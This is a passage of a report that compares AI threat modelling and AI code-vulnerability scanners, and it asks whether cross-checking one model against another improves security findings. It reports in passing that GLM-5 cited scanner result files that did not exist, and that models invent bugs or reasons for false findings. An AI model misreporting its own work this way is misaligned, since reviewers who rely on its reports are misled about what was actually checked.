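The models look more clearly wrong on another threat, eavesdropping on an internal network link. Nearly all of them chose only information disclosure and left out the spoofing and tampering that can follow. They also mostly omitted repudiation, which applies because an attacker who secretly alters messages makes it hard to prove who sent what. The five models agreed strongly on both the impersonation and the eavesdropping, so their agreement doesn't show which answer to trust.

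Worked examples in the prompt can also make models agree. For an attack that forces a phone to use weaker security, the prompt included a worked example of a nearly identical attack with the same labels. All five models classified the threat perfectly without internet search. If the example had contained a mistake, all five would probably have repeated it just as easily.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested eight small open models on the same six threats, in 52 configurations that varied the prompt format, the use of examples and the randomness of the output. Some of the models had extra training on telecommunications or security texts, but this didn't consistently help. A model trained on security texts therefore won't necessarily give a better second opinion.

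Many answers were unusable. A model might explain why a threat was spoofing and then label it tampering, or invent a seventh STRIDE type. The researchers therefore reduced each model's F1, the combined score that Song also used, by its share of invalid answers:

penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid answers)

The best configuration scored 68.75%. The highest raw accuracy, 83%, came from a tiny model that gave usable answers on only two of the six threats, and its penalised F1 was 25%. Another tiny model selected 29 of 30 possible labels on the threats it answered. Two models that both selected nearly every label would agree almost perfectly, but the team would learn nothing from their agreement. None of the models indicated that it could not decide.

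### Human references and human disagreement

The value of comparing an AI tool's threat model with an expert's depends on the expert, though it seems more solid than comparing two AI tools. For a master's thesis from Porto, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) analysed one application by hand to create a reference threat model. She then ran STRIDE GPT with three models and four prompts. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5 on consistency with the reference, plausibility, and coverage of targets, weaknesses and attacks.

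No combination of model and prompt came close to the reference on all six STRIDE types, and the best combination varied by type. The prompt that did best on most types combined step-by-step instructions with examples of generic threats to avoid. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave less detail than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Because the judge compared threats with the reference even when scoring plausibility, a model could have lost points for naming a real threat that Batista had overlooked.

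In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reduced the dependence on one person by building four references that represent the work of both novices and experts. They compared these with 56 threat models from six AI tools, for two systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The AI threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall and worst on expert-level threats. Two tools would probably both miss hard threats like these. However, software matched the threats by similarity of meaning, so it may have counted some threats as missed when the tools had found them.

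In the same benchmark, the prompt and the underlying model accounted for about equal shares of the differences in performance. A team that gives two vendors' models the same prompt therefore varies only one of these factors. Running one model with two quite different prompts might reveal as much, at lower cost.

Human teams also produce different threat models. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team used STRIDE and another used a variant designed to produce fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the other team 13. The researchers marked none as incorrect, but 15 of the STRIDE team's entries contained too little information to judge. That left 12 correct threats from the STRIDE team and 13 from the other. These similar totals don't show that the teams found the same threats.

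This evidence shows that two competent teams can produce lists of very different lengths without either making a recognisable mistake, but it doesn't establish a normal rate of agreement between experts. Low overlap between an AI tool's list and one expert's could therefore mean that the tool is poor, the expert's list is incomplete, or the two lists use different levels of detail.

### Test applications with known flaws

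Some applications contain vulnerabilities on purpose so that people can practise finding them. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used the known vulnerabilities in two of these applications as partial answer lists. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7, and VulnBank, a fake bank, had 63. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

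The researchers compared their tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE. They gave both tools the same diagrams but not the list of vulnerabilities. On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all seven vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered four. The researchers also tried giving ThreMoLIA more of VulnBank's documentation.

| Threat model of VulnBank | Vulnerabilities covered, of 63 |
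|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 |
| The last two ThreMoLIA lists merged | 58 |

Microsoft's tool covered every session management flaw and every flaw in the user's browser, but none of the ten in the bank's AI customer support. The best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all ten. A team that has only Microsoft's tool would clearly benefit from adding a language model. It is less certain that a team already using a language model would benefit from adding Microsoft's tool, because the merged ThreMoLIA list left only five vulnerabilities for that tool to find.

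The two ThreMoLIA lists with documentation also show how similar runs miss the same vulnerabilities. One list covered 54 vulnerabilities and missed 9, and the other covered 52 and missed 11. Together they covered 58, so they shared 48 if the merged list contains everything in both. Five vulnerabilities were missing from both lists, compared with the one or two expected if the misses had been independent. A capture–recapture estimate from the two lists would be 58.5 vulnerabilities in total, suggesting that almost none remained beyond the 58 found, although both lists had missed five.

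Coverage is a seriously flawed score because false threats don't lower it, so a tool can cover everything by listing enough threats. Adamov and colleagues correctly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability, so the answer list can't be used to distinguish valid extra threats from useless ones. This experiment did not evaluate ThreMoLIA's separate step for removing invented threats.

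GPT-5's training data may also include these public applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. The answer lists cover only flaws that somebody built in, so they omit threats like the employee who copies private photos from the database.

### When both models read the same description

If neither model accounts for a component, comparing their lists cannot reveal a threat to it. Suppose the description of the photo service says that the server makes previews but doesn't mention the image library. Model A will probably miss the malformed picture, and Model B will probably miss the file that unpacks into an enormous one. That leaves five entries on Model A's list and four on Model B's, with the forwarded link still on both.

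Leaving out a vulnerable component raises the overlap by attack path from 1/10 to 1/8 and lowers the capture–recapture estimate from 30 threats to 20. The analysis looks more complete by both measures, although the service itself hasn't changed.

A false statement in the description causes the same kind of problem. If it says that album links expire after a day when they never expire, both models may reason correctly from the description and agree that forwarding is a minor problem.

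The 5G experiment may contain a mild case of this. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy gave each model only the name of a threat, such as "AMF impersonation", without saying what the attacker would gain. All five models missed the viewpoint used in the reference. Pourhanifeh and colleagues included a short description of each threat, and the one for AMF impersonation mentions the disclosure of users' information. The two studies tested different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

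Software can also drop components without reporting it. When STRIDE GPT analysed code, it used to give the planning model an alphabetical slice of the important files, so a large folder early in the alphabet could use up the whole sample. On crAPI, another deliberately vulnerable application, this removed two of six services from the plan, yet the tool still reported the run as complete. Two models from different vendors, both run in that earlier version, could have agreed on every entry and missed both services. Version 0.20 samples files from across all the folders and marks subsystems that it skipped or failed to analyse.

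Tools can catch some omissions by asking people. *ThreatForest* shows its users what it has inferred about the system before it writes any threats, and an AI interviewer then asks follow-up questions. This should help if the person answering knows that the image library exists, but someone who has seen only the incomplete design document that the tool read will confirm the mistake.

A team could also give each model a description prepared from a different source. One might come from the source code, where the image library is easy to find, and the other from an interview with the people who run the service, who know which employees can open the database. Matching the components would then show the gaps before anyone compared threats. This would take more work than sending one document to two models, but the second model would have a real chance of having information that the first lacked.

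### Long lists and empty entries

*How could LLMs change threat modeling*, from Shostack + Friends, describes how threat modeling has gone wrong before. Developers once found important threats at a whiteboard and changed course, but less valuable, document-heavy processes replaced that practice. When Shostack joined Microsoft, its process had 17 steps, beginning with a list of every assumption. He also complains that AI-written threat models are confident in tone and tediously long, which is part of the same argument that a document can look thorough without helping anyone decide what to fix.

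*ThreatForest* generated an average of 241 mitigations from 12 threats per application. It based these partly on matches to MITRE ATT&CK, most of which its own panel had rejected. Merging the output of two AI tools like this would give the team even more to read.

Length would matter less if every entry had a clear purpose. Verreydt and colleagues found that STRIDE GPT had listed an instruction to "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a safeguard. ChatGPT gave the standard warning about brute-force attacks and the standard advice to limit attempts. The researchers argue that a useful entry identifies the flaw in the design, proposes a fix, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand.

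Generic entries are a particular problem for cross-checking because any two models are likely to produce them. "An attacker could impersonate a user" is true of nearly every website and will appear on both lists, while the image library's flaw takes more thought to find and may appear on only one. A team that prioritizes shared entries could therefore start with the least informative ones. It would do better to remove entries that fit any website before calculating the overlap.

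The best argument for AI threat models is that many teams, such as small companies without a security specialist, would otherwise have none. Threat modeling takes time and expertise, which Batista says limits its adoption. From a diagram alone, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities, which is more than Microsoft's tool covered and far better than having no threat model.

Shostack's objection still applies to that company, since it has nobody who can recognise a bad entry. But the list does some good if it leads the developers to check whether album links expire, even if half of its other entries are useless. The greater danger is that the company treats the list as complete and stops looking for other threats.

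### Whether cross-checking makes threat models better

No published study appears to have measured whether checking one AI threat model against another improves the result. The closest is *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, which compared a single AI agent with two working together, using three models and 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. It concludes that models can speed up threat modeling and find plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but still lack the depth and reliability of experts. Its published summary doesn't report whether two agents did better than one. Having two agents collaborate also differs from having a team compare two lists produced independently.

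Developers have built cross-checking into their tools. In *ASTRIDE* (2025), several models identify threats from a diagram, and OpenAI's gpt-oss combines their answers into one threat model. This might remove some individual mistakes, but all the models read the same diagram. In *ThreatForest*, three AI raters score each threat from different angles, and a fourth agent can confirm or lower their scores but not raise them. This makes the scores more cautious but doesn't add missing threats, even though completeness is one of the criteria.

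The merged ThreMoLIA list covered more vulnerabilities than either list alone, but merging lists can never reduce coverage. Whether the merged list was better depends on how many useless threats came with the four extra vulnerabilities, which Adamov and colleagues did not count. People might also use the output badly. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a study plan published in advance, points out that earlier experiments on threat analysis had not examined how to help people judge whether a threat is valid.

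A convincing test would give several teams the same systems and the same amount of time. Some teams would get two threat lists from one model, and others would get one list from each of two models. Without the first group, researchers could mistake the benefit of running a model twice for the benefit of using a different one, as Song's experiment with two GPT-5.4 reviews suggests. The researchers would then count the real and false threats each team accepted, and the real ones it rejected. They should also leave a component out of some system descriptions to see whether any team notices.

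## Several AI tools run on the same real code

Findings in source code are easier to compare than threats, because each report points to particular lines. Researchers compared security tools before language models wrote the reports. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) followed the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. The engines often disagreed, but some groups of engines made such closely related errors that the researchers warned against treating those engines as independent.

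The same year, Durieux, Ferreira and colleagues ran nine analysers on about 47,500 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. The analysers flagged 97% of the contracts as vulnerable, but four or more rarely reported the same flaw. On 69 contracts with known flaws, the best tool found 27% of the flaws and all nine together found 42%. Taking a vote among these analysers would therefore discard nearly all the flaws they report. The risk with antivirus engines is different, because a vote among them could count one result several times.

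Companies that sell security products or services have run most of the recent comparisons of language models. Echo and Contrast Security sell products, and SRLabs sells security reviews. Their advice tends to suit their business. Contrast, for example, makes tools that watch software as it runs, and it recommends combining AI scanners with such tools. None of the three companies is neutral, but their counts are still useful.

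### One shared issue out of 121

In November 2026 Echo gave the same code to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The code came from three widely used open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Each model searched each project once, using Echo's instructions and tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, the nine runs produced 446 findings. After Echo removed false positives, duplicates and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

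A rule that accepted an issue only if at least two models reported it would have dropped 100 of the 121 issues, or 83%. Some of those were real, as far as Echo could test them. For example, GLM-5.3 found six issues in one of the Java libraries that passed a proof-of-concept test, but the rule would have dropped them because the other two models missed them.

It is unknown how many of the other 94 are real, because Echo tested only findings the models had rated High or Critical. It ran automated proof-of-concept tests on 55, and 42 passed. Echo cautions that the 42 may include duplicates, since each model that found a bug could get credit for it, and that passing a test does not mean a project's maintainers have confirmed the bug.

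| Model | Findings that passed | Cost of the search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 25 | $303 | 198 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | $22 | 174 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | $30 | 24 minutes |

Mythos did best overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven passes on the second Java library. A team already paying for Mythos could have added both other models for $52, about a sixth of its Mythos spending, and gained up to 17 more passes. Echo says the costs reflect its own access terms, so other teams may pay different prices. The costs also exclude the work of checking what the models reported.

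The models were poor at rating severity. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they classified 45% of the issues as High or Critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. Both percentages seem to be shares of all 121 issues, which makes the models look worse than they were. Of the 55 findings that Echo tested, 31 (56%) were confirmed as High.

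One issue in the JavaScript package shows the limits of voting on severity. GLM-5.3 rated it Critical, Mythos rated it High, and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour rather than a bug. The automated test rated it Low. The disagreement correctly showed that something was wrong, but taking the middle answer would have given High. Severity errors also affected which findings Echo tested. Mythos found a publicly known flaw but rated it Medium, so Echo never tested it.

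Chao's estimator, which uses the number of issues found once and twice to estimate how many exist in total, gives

N = 121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

This suggests that the three models together missed about 167 issues, which would bring the total to 288. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has confirmed most of the 121 issues found, and the formula squares the number found by only one model, which magnifies any error in it. The estimated total would fall to 190 if a quarter of the one-model issues were false, and to 224 if a second reader decided that five more pairs of reports each described the same issue. Without the correction for a small number of lists, the formula gives a total of 371. The estimate supports, at most, the conclusion that the models were still finding new issues when Echo stopped.

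### How much a tool disagrees with itself

Echo ran each of the three models only once per project, so some of their disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a difference in what the models look for. Suppose that a single model ran three times and that each run found a random sixth of 288 issues. On average, 100 issues would appear in one run only, 20 in two runs, and 1.3 in all three. These counts almost exactly match Echo's, even though all three runs used the same model.

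To tell the two explanations apart, a team has to know how often each tool repeats its own findings. Contrast Security found that three AI scanners agreed on 5% of findings on the same codebase, while one scanner run three times on identical code reproduced 17% of its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). One of the company's product pages puts agreement among the three scanners at 6%. Claude Security reproduced 25% of its findings over three scans, according to SC Media.

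The natural comparison for the 5% is therefore 17%, not 100%, because if three vendors had sold the same scanner, their reports would have agreed on only 17% of findings. On comparable code, differences between scanners account for the drop from 17% to 5%, and the instability of each scanner accounts for the drop from 100% to 17%.

Agreement among three runs also looks worse than agreement between two, because a finding has to appear every time. Suppose a scanner has a fixed set of possible findings and reports each with probability q on every run. Of the findings that appear in at least one of three runs, the share that appears in all three is

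q³ / (1 − (1−q)³)

This equals 17% when q is about 0.53. Two runs of the same scanner would then have an overlap of q/(2−q), or about 0.36. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* measured overlaps of 0.35 to 0.83 between pairs of runs, so 0.36 is near the bottom of that range. But the study counted only confirmed flaws, while Contrast counted everything the scanner reported, and false positives may well vary more from run to run than real flaws do.

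By the same formula, a model that found a random sixth of the issues on each run would have an overlap with itself of only about 0.09. Every configuration in the academic study was much more stable than that. If Echo's models repeat their own findings about as consistently as the models in that study, most of their disagreement comes from differences between the models. Echo could have tested this directly by running each model a second time, for about another $355.

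PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and argues that variation between runs can be an advantage when searching for flaws. A second run of a cheap tool may find a flaw that the first missed. But variation also makes progress harder to track, since a flaw that is missing from the next scan may still be in the code.

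A tool can also be repeatable without being good. The most repeatable configuration in the academic study was Gemma-4-31B, a small open model from Google, with an overlap of 0.83 between its two runs. It found about 21 confirmed flaws per run. GLM-5.3 had an overlap of only 0.51 but found about 121.

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, found something similar with add-ons for the website software WordPress. They had six models examine four add-ons, each with a known vulnerability, and ran each of five prompts three times per add-on. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times in 95% of cases, the most of any model, but it also had the most vulnerabilities that it missed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent in only 75% of cases but had the highest detection rate, 63%. Two Qwen models were consistent in half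 of cases.

### Mistakes that several models repeat

All six models missed the vulnerability in one of the WordPress add-ons, an image gallery called Responsive Lightbox. An attacker could store a script on the website that would later run in visitors' browsers. Each model had three runs with each of five prompts, and all 90 attempts failed, including the 36 in which the prompt named the type of vulnerability. A team comparing the 90 reports would have found many disagreements about other things, but nothing to suggest that this flaw existed.

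Models can also agree repeatedly on a flaw that isn't there. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test on code from the operating system FreeBSD, before and after its developers repaired a vulnerability. Every model recognised the vulnerable version. But three older open models from different companies, GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, also called the repaired version vulnerable in every run and invented reasons why. If a team had used these three as a panel, all of them would have confirmed the false finding, and more runs would have made it look more certain.

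Stronger models share mistakes too. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs. In wolfSSL, another encryption library, both examined the right part of the code but misread the cryptographic rule it was supposed to follow.

### Different prompts and different context

Two vendors' products usually differ in more than the model. Each has its own prompt, way of choosing files and tools for reading them. When a team compares the products, some of the apparent difference between the models may come from these other parts.

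SRLabs compared four models on two web applications, a financial dashboard and a voting site. Nohl reports in *Beyond Fable* that the models found 53 categories of vulnerability in total, only two of which were found by all four. GLM-5 found seven genuine flaws that the other models missed, Gemma 4 found three, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 found two each. Gemma, which ran on a laptop, detected that permission checks had been disabled in five parts of the dashboard, but Claude, a much larger model, did not.

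The count of two categories shared by all four models exaggerates their disagreement, because Gemma ran only on the dashboard and could not find categories that occurred only in the voting site. But two models can find the same category without finding the same flaw, just as two threat models can share a STRIDE type without sharing an attack. Most of the totals also count raw findings that nobody had validated.

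SRLabs did not give all the models the same prompt. Claude received a general instruction and decided for itself which files to read, while the two small models received six narrow tasks with exact file paths. When SRLabs split the work on the dashboard into several prompts, Claude's findings rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54, but Gemma's rose only from 12 to 17. Claude and GLM-5 therefore each produced very different lists depending on the prompts, without any change of vendor.

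SRLabs also had two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, each write prompts for Qwen. With Opus's prompts, Qwen reported that people could vote without logging in, which it never reported with Fable's. But it also missed known difficult bugs that it found with Fable's prompts.

How much code a model sees at once also affects whether it agrees with others. In *Needles and haystacks*, a comparison by Semgrep, another security vendor, all three leading models identified the faulty function and the type of bug when given individual functions. When the models had to search a whole file, Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded where the other failed. This task was harder, and the prompt contained less of the answer.

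The October 2026 study *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* tested prompts and models more carefully. It used a production program that passes requests to language models, left unnamed because some of the flaws were still unrepaired. The main comparison covered 24 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, each run twice. Of the 265 confirmed flaws, 38 (14.3%) were found by only one combination.

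That share is much lower than Echo's 83%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The academic study used 24 combinations and 48 runs, so each flaw had far more chances to be found a second time. It also required a working proof of concept for new flaws, which removes most false positives, and false positives are probably more common among findings that only one model reports.

The researchers then gave four of the models three starting points. The first was a short prompt. The second was a long prompt with an explanation of severity, a list of vulnerability types and instructions for avoiding false positives. The third added a map of which functions call which, produced by the code analysis tool CodeQL. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

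| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Long prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GLM-5.1 found fewer than half as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the short prompt, but more than four fifths as many with the long one. A team that tested both models with its own short prompt might wrongly conclude that GLM-5.1 was too weak to be a useful second tool. Only Gemma found more flaws with the map than with the long prompt. The other three models found fewer flaws with the map, and it also shifted their reports away from passwords in log files and toward flaws that let attackers redirect the server's requests.

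These differences come from only two runs on one codebase. The long prompt and map lowered GPT-5.5's total from 88 with the short prompt to 78 in the first run, but raised it from 72 to 82 in the second. Someone who ran the comparison only once would have reported a clear benefit or a clear harm, although the average effect over the two runs was zero.

### Asking for a second opinion on the findings

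In the academic study, each model shortened its own long list of findings rather than leaving that to a second model. After its search, the model reviewed its findings in a separate session and decided which to keep, a step the researchers call revalidation. For 12 of the models, the researchers then checked the findings discarded in this step.

The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. On review, 680 of these (55%) were real, 541 were false, and 11 were uncertain. But a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another report of the same flaw, so the models lost fewer than 680 real flaws. After the researchers merged duplicates within each run, the models had kept 3,979 real flaws and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals add up all the runs, so the same flaw can count many times, and they include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

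The loss depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 98% of the real flaws it had found, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. A team could estimate its own tool's loss by having someone review a random sample of the rejected reports, which few teams otherwise have a reason to open.

Contrast instead used a panel of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge 523 findings that Claude Opus had produced. According to SC Media, the panel confirmed 14.9% (about 78) as real and sent 57% (about 298) to a person for review. About half of those sent for review were false.

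The other half were presumably real, so the panel would have left about 149 real findings unsettled, nearly twice as many as it confirmed. A team that acted only on the confirmed findings would have missed about two thirds of the real ones, even if all the panel's confirmations and rejections were right. The panel was still somewhat useful, because it cut the number of findings people had to read from 523 to 298. But it was less independent than it looks, because one of its three members was the model that had written the findings.

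SRLabs also found that GLM-5's report cited result files from two conventional scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, but those files did not exist on disk. The model had either invented the scans or described steps it never carried out. A second model that saw only the report might reasonably take the cited scans as independent support for the finding. Checking that the cited files exist takes a few seconds and requires no judgement about security.

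### What it costs to read the findings

Milstein (2026), writing on behalf of Contrast in *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, says the usual pitch for AI scanners is that a company points the tool at its code and gets a security report an hour later. Contrast tried this on 1.8 million lines of code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings.

Contrast Security assumes that a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, and needs half an hour to read each finding. At $36 per finding, reading all of them would cost about $128,000 and take the engineer close to a full year, not including repairs.

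Both sides of this comparison depend on assumptions. Help Net Security's *91% noise* cites an estimate of about 10 minutes per finding for a more conventional kind of scanner, which would reduce the triage cost to about $43,000. The $315 paid for a simple scan. Contrast estimates that a thorough scan of the same code by several cooperating AI agents would cost between $43,000 and $107,000, which could be as much as the triage. Even so, a team that runs a simple scan can expect to spend far more on triage than on the scan.

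Severity ratings are too unreliable to justify reading only the highly rated findings to save time. Contrast found that its scanner gave some of the same findings different ratings on different runs, and its head of security, David Lindner, compares filtering on such ratings to "picking from a coin flip". That probably goes too far, since 31 of the 55 findings that Echo tested turned out to be High.

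Having a second model discard false positives looks more promising. To estimate what a team would gain and lose, suppose 15% of the 3,560 findings are real, so 534 are real and 3,026 are false. Suppose also that the second model discards 60% of the false findings and 20% of the real ones. These two rates are invented, but neither seems extreme given the evidence above.

The second model then discards about 1,816 false findings, which saves about $65,000 of wasted triage. It also discards 107 real flaws, and the time the engineer doesn't spend on those brings the total saving to about $69,000. Elastic, a software company that uses AI to triage reports from outside researchers, puts the price at roughly $2 per report. At that rate, the second model would cost about $7,000 here.

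The team saves about $650 for each of the 107 real flaws it loses, so it loses money overall if those flaws would cost it more than that on average. A flaw that exposes customers' private photos would cost far more than $650, but a minor flaw in an internal tool may not.

The trade-off gets worse as the first tool gets better. The table holds the second model's error rates constant and varies only the share of findings that are real. The middle row uses the share implied by Contrast's panel, assuming that all the findings it rejected were false. The last row uses the share found in outside reviews of findings by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model in Echo's test. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 1,726 of the 1,900 findings that security firms had reviewed were real.

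| Share of findings that are real | Real flaws lost | Triage cost avoided | Saving per real flaw lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 107 | $69,000 | $650 |
| 43% | 306 | $55,000 | $180 |
| 91% | 648 | $30,000 | $47 |

A filter that is reasonable for a noisy scanner can therefore be a serious mistake for an accurate one. A company that upgrades its scanner but keeps the same filter might make this mistake without noticing, because its triage bill would still go down.

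The team can use the second model's verdicts to decide what to read first, rather than to delete findings. If 15% of the findings are real, the second model confirms 1,638 findings, of which 427 are real. Reading these costs about $138 per real flaw, compared with about $650 among the rejected findings. An engineer who starts with the confirmed findings reaches most of the real flaws in less than half the time it would take to read everything, and can then read a sample of the rejected findings to check whether the model rejected any important flaws.

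## Case reports from teams that cross-check

Several teams have published accounts of using a second model to check findings on real code. They describe whole projects, so they include details that experiments usually leave out, such as how a wrong verdict came about and who corrected it. None gives results for the same work without the second model, so they are better evidence of how cross-checking fails than of how much it helps.

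### The Refute-or-Promote campaign

In April 2026, Agarwal published results from Refute-or-Promote, a method in which reviewing models are told to prove a finding wrong. Reviewing models usually have to judge whether a finding is right. Agarwal used the method for 31 days on seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard.

Several agents search different parts of a program for vulnerabilities. Each gets different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of the most frequently edited files, and has to explain why the candidate vulnerabilities it finds might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages.

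| Stage | Who takes part | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | One supporter and two opponents | The opponents get only the claim |
| B | Two supporters and three opponents | One opponent gets the full record, one gets only the claim, and one, a more capable model, gets a selective summary |
| C | Agents that test the flaw and recheck its severity | The code, and a machine to run it on |
| D | At least one critic from another model family | A short summary and places to start reading |

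Opponents who receive only the claim have to work out from the code whether it is true. Agarwal wanted to prevent anchoring, in which a reviewer who has read a persuasive case for a flaw adopts its assumptions. A candidate passes stage A only if the supporter describes a plausible attack and neither opponent can point to code that refutes the claim.

The search produced about 171 security candidates, and the reviewers rejected about 135 of them, or 79%. Stage A rejected about 63% of the candidates, and stage B rejected about 42% of the rest. Together, those stages account for about 134 rejections, which leaves only one for the last two stages, although Agarwal credits the critic from the other family with about five. The figures are inconsistent because Agarwal combined several rounds of searching and assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, without a second person to check.

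Agarwal attributes about 3% of all rejections to the critic. That figure understates its contribution, because the critic came last and reviewed only candidates that the other reviewers had passed. About 36 candidates survived, so the critic reviewed at most about 41 and rejected at least one in eight of them.

The critic also checked proposed repairs to libfuse, which lets ordinary programs provide file systems on Linux. It found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that Claude models had approved, along with three bugs that the models had missed. Nobody knows how many errors the critic missed, so 3 of 19 is a minimum. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler cites a benchmark of 213 repair tasks on which the best AI agent succeeded 59% of the time. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, so even always picking the right repair from all the agents' attempts would have solved only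 69% of the tasks.

The 79% rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. Outside confirmation is more informative, but it covers only some of the 36 remaining findings. Four flaws received CVE numbers, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Maintainers accepted eight other security fixes without a CVE number, and at least one problem concerned compliance with a government encryption standard.

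### Unanimous mistakes in both directions

The first OpenSSL campaign involved more than 80 agents. Ten reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, all confirmed a flaw called a padding oracle. A program with this flaw reacts differently to correctly and incorrectly padded messages, and an attacker can use the difference to decrypt a message without the key.

The reviewers had assumed that correct padding always gives OpenSSL the real key to the message, but that is true only of the original message. If an attacker has altered the message, even correct padding produces a wrong key, and decryption fails just as it does with bad padding. A separate agent with no earlier context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them. Agarwal then required a test for every security finding.

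Reviewers made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. One candidate flaw was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. In the fourth round of review, every reviewer rejected it because they thought triggering it would take at least 174 MB of data, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent, assigned to search for other combinations of dimensions, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

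In a third case, three agents working on wolfSSL read the same specification and all put the bytes of a key in the wrong order. A more capable model that started without seeing their reasoning noticed the mistake.

Agarwal doesn't credit another company's model with any of these three corrections. They came from running a test, giving an agent a different task, and starting without the earlier reasoning, all of which a team can do with one vendor's models. But the first OpenSSL campaign predates the method's final form, so it doesn't show whether a critic from another model family would have caught the false assumption.

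Agarwal was the only operator, had expertise in the field and made the important decisions, including the one to revive the lcms2 flaw. Nobody has repeated the campaign. Agarwal also ran no ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time to see what changes. The rules came from the failures, including 56 from OpenSSL, so most of the results come from earlier versions of the method. Only the lcms2 and wolfSSL campaigns used something close to the final version, and in those campaigns the reviewers rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

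About 15 agents found two CVEs in libfuse, while more than 80 had found none in the first OpenSSL campaign. Libfuse may have had more flaws left to find, so the difference may not show that the method worked. AISLE, a company that makes an AI scanner, had already reported 12 CVEs in OpenSSL in January 2026.

### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has a much larger pipeline for its own code. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a model asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". Cloudflare therefore added a second agent that tries to disprove each finding. The second agent has a different prompt and model, and it can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare says this works far better than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures.

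Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a later version, which had scanned 128 code repositories. For each finding, the searching agent must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. Ordinary software then checks that the files named in the finding exist, and an isolated agent tries to disprove the finding. Findings that pass both checks go to a second system, which runs on a different model. That system merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw on Cloudflare's live services.

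Cloudflare uses two models mainly because one model tends to examine all the code in the same way. When Cloudflare ran different models on the same target, each found a different share of the bugs. The company also wants to be able to replace a model if its vendor changes or withdraws it, which would be a good reason to use two models even if the second caught no extra mistakes.

| Point in the pipeline | Findings |
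|---|---|
| Raw reports | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | 12,057 |
| In the second system, including another scanner's findings | 13,841 |
| After removal of duplicates | 8,399 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

The largest reduction came before the second model reviewed any reports. According to the later post, one model runs the whole discovery system, including the first validation. The 8,742 reports that dropped out at that stage include duplicates and findings that a person still had to reproduce, so not all of them were false.

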